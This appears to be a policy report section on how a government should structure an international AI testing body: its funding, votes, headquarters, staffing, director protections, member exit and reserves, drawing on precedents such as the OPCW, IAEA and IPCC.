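A middle power that hopes to found an inspectorate needs a more definite promise from the developer's home state. Before paying for a headquarters, it should ask which law would require the developer to admit inspectors, and whether an export order like the one of June 2026 could force those inspectors to leave.

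## What to settle before signing: money, votes, staff and exit

Before signing a charter, a government needs to know who will pay, who will vote, who will work for the new body and what happens when a member leaves. Members that join later can seldom change these terms, so the terms matter as much to a backer as to a founder. In November 2026 the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, as Deutsch reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The shortfall may force it to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

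### Money

The IAEA planned a regular operating budget of €435.8 million for 2025, about five times the OPCW's. Britain's AI Security Institute, which serves one country, has a smaller budget. The ministry that funds it allotted £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year after that, through 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025).

Suppose an international testing body costs $200 million a year. The table compares three ways to raise the money.

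| Formula | Largest payer owes | Left if that payer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty members pay equal shares | $10 million | $190 million (95%) |
| UN-style scale with a 22% ceiling | $44 million | $156 million (78%) |
| Levy of 0.15% on $135 billion of company revenue | About $101 million, if one company earns half the revenue | About $101 million (50%) |

The levy would raise about $203 million. This estimate is based on unaudited figures for leading developers' annualized revenue, taken from press reports.

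Equal shares best protect the body's budget if a member leaves. But $10 million is trivial for Germany and a lot for Barbados, so equal shares suit a small group of rich states.

#### Compulsory dues

The UN scale charges members mainly by national income, so poor countries can afford to join, but the body depends on a few large payers. The UN climate convention uses this scale. China's share there has risen from 15% to 20%, and the United States is charged 22%, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι χώρες συμφώνησαν σε αύξηση 10% του προϋπολογισμού του ΟΗΕ*. At those shares, the testing body would keep $116 million, or 58% of its budget, if both countries left.

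Nobody can force a state to pay its dues. IAEA rules require members to pay within 30 days of the request. *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 more than half the members had not paid that year's dues, and the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* reports that members also still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of that year's total. The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the budget and increasingly pay late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

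An IAEA member more than two years behind on its dues can lose its vote, but that may not worry a powerful state. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, lost its vote there in 2013 and began to repay its debt only when it rejoined ten years later. An AI body could put more pressure on members in arrears by withholding early test results, though it should still warn them of immediate dangers.

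Rich members can also hold the whole budget down. According to The Korea Times, the main Western contributors, who coordinate in the Geneva Group, first allowed UN bodies no growth beyond inflation and later no increase at all. In 2025 the climate convention's secretariat asked for a 24.4% increase and got 10%, which left it with enough for 74% of its core work, according to Daily Maverick's *A small UNFCCC budget fight signals a big climate justice crisis* (2025). A testing body on a frozen budget would fall behind faster than these bodies, because larger models usually cost more to test. Its charter could at least tie dues to inflation.

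The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lets each member choose how many units to pay. Each unit costs CHF 318,000 a year in 2026 and 2027. The ITU counts almost 356 units, which bring in about CHF 113 million of its CHF 160 million budget for 2026. These terms may make it easier for hesitant states to join, but they also let a large member reduce its contribution without leaving.

Whatever the funding formula, a founder should watch who pays in the first two years. If a large member falls behind on its payments while it still supports the body politically, it will probably pay even less after a disagreement.

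#### Gifts with conditions

Voluntary gifts are the quickest way to fund a new body because no parliament has to ratify a scale of dues, but donors can also withdraw them quickly. The UN refugee agency depends almost entirely on gifts, and donors earmark much of the money for projects they favour. The United States gave the agency more than $800 million in 2025, nearly a quarter of all contributions, and about $110 million in 2026, according to Arab News' *UN refugee agency scales back posts and budget for 2027*.

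Earmarking a gift, or reserving it for a particular purpose, also changes who makes decisions. The political scientist Erin Graham argues that it replaces collective decisions by the members with separate bargains between each donor and the staff. For example, if one government paid an AI body only to test Chinese models, the board could vote for other priorities but would have no money for them.

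Earmarking may also make the work worse. If each donor wanted its own account of how its money was spent, a small testing team would have to write reports instead of running tests.

Earmarked income can also be less stable. The International Development Law Organization, which promotes the rule of law, expected its restricted income to fall from €39.3 million in its 2025 budget to €25 million in 2026, and its unrestricted income to rise from €11.2 million to €11.6 million.

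Compulsory dues don't solve the problem if they are too low. The IAEA's regular budget did not cover €160.8 million of the operational work it planned for 2025. An AI charter could require the body to pay for its core tests from dues and put gifts into a common fund that the whole board controls. The board will have lost much of its authority if donors start choosing which developers the body examines.

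#### A levy on developers

A levy makes the companies that create the risk pay for the oversight, and its revenue grows with the industry. The body would still depend on the companies' home states, because only those states can make them pay. Its income could also be more concentrated than under the UN scale, as the table shows, and the largest developers could use that to capture the body.

Revenue can fall as well. If the companies earned $90 billion instead of $135 billion, the same levy would raise $135 million. To avoid such swings, governments could set the budget first and divide the bill among developers by revenue. They should collect the money themselves, so that a company could not withhold payment after a bad test result. A levy would work best on top of dues, to cover the cost of testing each company's models. If developers tried to negotiate their bills directly with the testers,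 that would be an early warning of capture.

### Votes, vetoes and the headquarters

Small states usually want one vote each, while large payers want votes in proportion to money. If votes followed the UN-style scale above, the largest payer would have 22% and could block any decision that required more than 78%. The International Monetary Fund also ties votes to money. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes there and can block the most important decisions, which need 85%.

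A two-thirds threshold, by contrast, would let two home states with 22% and 20% of the votes block a decision together but not separately. The other members would have only 58% if both states opposed it, but at least 78% if just one did. This is sensible for rules that developers must follow, since a rule that both Washington and Beijing opposed would be very hard to enforce anyway.

When members of the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, can't reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that provide 60% of the contributions. In an AI body, this rule would stop rich states from outvoting everyone else and stop a large number of small states from spending money that others provide.

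Reserved board seats give the home states of leading AI companies a reason to join, as they did at the IAEA. The charter should tie these seats to a measure such as a country's share of the computing power used for frontier AI, and require a recalculation every two or three years. Otherwise a country could keep its seat long after its companies had fallen behind.

#### Votes on the budget and on findings

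A government can use a budget vote to influence work it has no right to change directly. The UN climate panel makes its main decisions by consensus where possible, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the panel's members failed for the sixth meeting in a row to settle the budget and the dates of the next reports. Many countries wanted the reports in 2028, in time for a review of climate policy, while a group led by Saudi Arabia, India and Russia preferred 2029.

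The states seeking delay first proposed a partial budget, which would have limited the panel's work, a French diplomatic source told La Nación (*ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*). China had also resisted the earlier dates, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. After it joined the majority on the budget, the others gave way. On 4 December, less than a month before the old budget ran out, the members approved about CHF 10 million for 2027 and put off the question of dates until March.

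The OPCW needs only a two-thirds majority to pass its budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. That is a better rule for an AI body. The charter should also say that last year's budget continues if members can't agree, so that no member gains by delaying.

Negotiators can agree that inspections and the publication of findings will go ahead unless members vote to stop them. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI charter could let the director publish a test result unless three quarters of the board objected. A member that insists on approving each publication in advance is asking for a veto over the findings.

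#### Where to put it

A founder that offers a building and pays the first rent can get the body working sooner. China has secured WAICO's headquarters for Shanghai. But the host also decides who may enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN in New York, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Testers from a rival country could likewise be refused visas to visit an AI laboratory.

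A testing body would attract spies, so choosing a neutral host country is not enough. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to hack the OPCW from a car parked beside its headquarters. A small neutral country might not have caught them. One solution is to put the testing body's headquarters in a neutral state with a capable security service and test the most sensitive models at secure sites in the developers' home countries.

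The founding government should not take the headquarters, the first director's post and a blocking vote together. If it asks for all three, other states can reasonably conclude that they are paying for its national agency.

### Staff

An international body can't match what AI companies pay. Employing 300 testers at a total cost of $250,000 each would take $75 million of the testing body's $200 million budget. At $1 million each, they would cost $300 million, more than the whole budget.

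An oversight body can offer staff opportunities that no single developer can, such as studying several companies' unreleased models. It could also pay above the usual UN scale for a small number of technical posts. Short contracts would help people return to industry before their skills become outdated. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years in total, though this also makes it lose experienced inspectors.

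Staff who expect to join a developer soon may hesitate to criticise it. A one-year ban on leaving to work for any company they have tested would reduce this conflict of interest. A longer ban would discourage good candidates unless the body paid them during it.

#### Secondment and clearance

Secondment, in which a government lends an employee and usually keeps paying the salary, can staff a laboratory within months. The IAEA uses many experts this way. But seconded testers depend on their home government for their next promotion. The charter could limit secondees to a quarter of testing posts and bar them from testing their own country's developers. If the body still relies on borrowed staff for most of its tests after three years, its members probably do not want it to have its own expertise.

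Home states will want testers to have security clearance before seeing sensitive models. If each state issues its own clearances, it can exclude foreigners without saying so. The United States might clear British testers within weeks and leave Kenyans waiting for years. A common vetting procedure with a deadline and a right of appeal would make such exclusion harder.

States may also reject inspectors after the body has hired them. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its inspection agreement allowed. An AI charter could let each member reject a small number of inspectors and treat any further rejection as refusing the inspection itself.

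#### The director

Large funders can pressure the director even when their dues are compulsory. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, and threatened to withhold its funding. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his post back.

Bustani would have kept his post if removing him had required a majority of all the OPCW's members, because fewer than half of the roughly 145 members at the time voted for it. Requiring a larger majority of votes cast would not have saved him, since 87% of those who voted for or against wanted him to go. A single fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would also help protect a director. When a member threatens to withhold its dues over the choice of director, others should expect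 it to make the same threat over a test result.

### Exit

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that they no longer served American interests. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists them. They include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN climate convention and the International Renewable Energy Agency, which the United States had first resisted and then joined. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

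#### What happened to the budgets

The climate panel was short of money before the order. In 2025 its members gave CHF 3.8 million and it spent CHF 6.9 million, so its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million, according to preliminary figures from the IPCC (2026). By June 2026 it had received only 19% of that year's approved budget, PINA reported. If it spent as planned and contributions stayed at the 2025 level, its money would run out by the end of 2028, before it finished its current assessment.

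Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes this shortage to both the loss of US funding and uneven support from other countries, and notes that a handful of wealthy countries could fill the gap. The panel's secretariat estimated that members would have to give CHF 5.8 million a year, 52% more than in 2025, for the panel to finish the assessment and still have CHF 5 million for an orderly closure.

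Most of the panel's money helps experts from poorer countries take part, so cuts hurt those countries first. The Lowy Institute notes that rich states can rely on their own research institutions, and recommends predictable, treaty-like funding. When the panel ran short in 2017, members discussed compulsory payments and money from companies and foundations, according to Aktuell Hållbarhet's *IPCC drabbat av ekonomisk kris sedan flera länder slutat betala*. Sweden raised its donation from 660,000 kronor to 2.7 million, but the panel still depends on donations. The founders of an AI body should write dues into its charter at the start, while they still have bargaining power.

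Reporter.gr reported in 2025 that Bloomberg Philanthropies had promised to cover the American share of the climate convention's funding. This keeps the secretariat open, but the treaty does not oblige a private foundation to keep paying.

A state can do similar damage without leaving, by withholding money. The United States kept its membership of the OPCW and the IAEA, neither of which is among the 66. But Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) reported that it was limiting money for two nonproliferation agencies, although its own State Department had said they directly advanced American security. The United States also owed the UN $826 million for 2025 and almost $660 million for earlier years, according to Zaikova's *UN to cut 2026 budget by 7% due to financial crisis*. It later planned to pay $725 million, about half of that debt, according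 to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*.

#### Reserves

The climate panel can't demand money, but it began 2025 with enough cash for about two and a half years at that year's spending. The UN can demand dues, yet it began 2026 with no cash reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. The panel's savings gave it time to look for new donors, while the UN had to cut its budget by 7% and eliminate 2,900 jobs.

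A testing body could keep a reserve equal to two years of its largest member's dues. In the example above that is $88 million (2 × $44 million), and collecting it over five years would add $17.6 million a year, or 8.8%, to members' bills. Drawing on the reserve for ordinary salaries would suggest that dues are too low. The charter should let the body keep money it has not spent. UN rules require the organisation to credit unspent funds to its members, even if it couldn't spend them because some members had paid late.

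#### Notice, review and handover

A notice period gives other members time to replace a departing state's contributions, but only if that state keeps paying until it leaves. The United States gave the World Health Organization a year's notice in January 2025, then left without settling its dues. The chemical weapons treaty requires only 90 days' notice. A long notice period may discourage cautious governments from joining. A reasonable compromise is to require six months' notice and a deposit of one year's dues on joining, which the body keeps if the member leaves in debt. Developers in the departing state should still have to admit testers until the notice period ends.

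A review date protects members who accept unequal terms at the start. But it needs a default outcome, because the side that benefits from the old terms can otherwise delay changing them, as the United States did at Intelsat. The charter could provide that the founder's extra votes and reserved posts end on the review date unless the others vote to extend them.

The founder can plan to give up control in the same way. ICANN's handover took 18 years partly because nobody had set a date that the United States could not move. In the testing body, a founder might pay $120 million in the first year and $19 million less each year after that, reaching $44 million in the fifth. Other members' payments would have to rise from $80 million to $156 million. If they have not begun to rise by the second year, the founder should find out why before it builds anything permanent.

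### A checklist for a new body

A government that joins later can make its own payments depend on four tests, which are roughly in order of difficulty.

1. **Members have paid in funds.** Pledges and approved budgets don't count. The UN refugee agency had a budget of $10.6 billion for 2025 and received $3.6 billion. A new body should have most of its first year's dues in the bank, including the largest member's.
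2. **The body has hired staff.** It needs a director and enough testers on its own contracts to run an evaluation without borrowing a national team.
3. **A developer has granted access.** The testers should have examined at least one unreleased model, under a law or contract that still applies if the developer dislikes the result.
4. **The body has published a finding against a member's wishes.** The OPCW passed this test in April 2020, when its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. Syria was a member and denied it.
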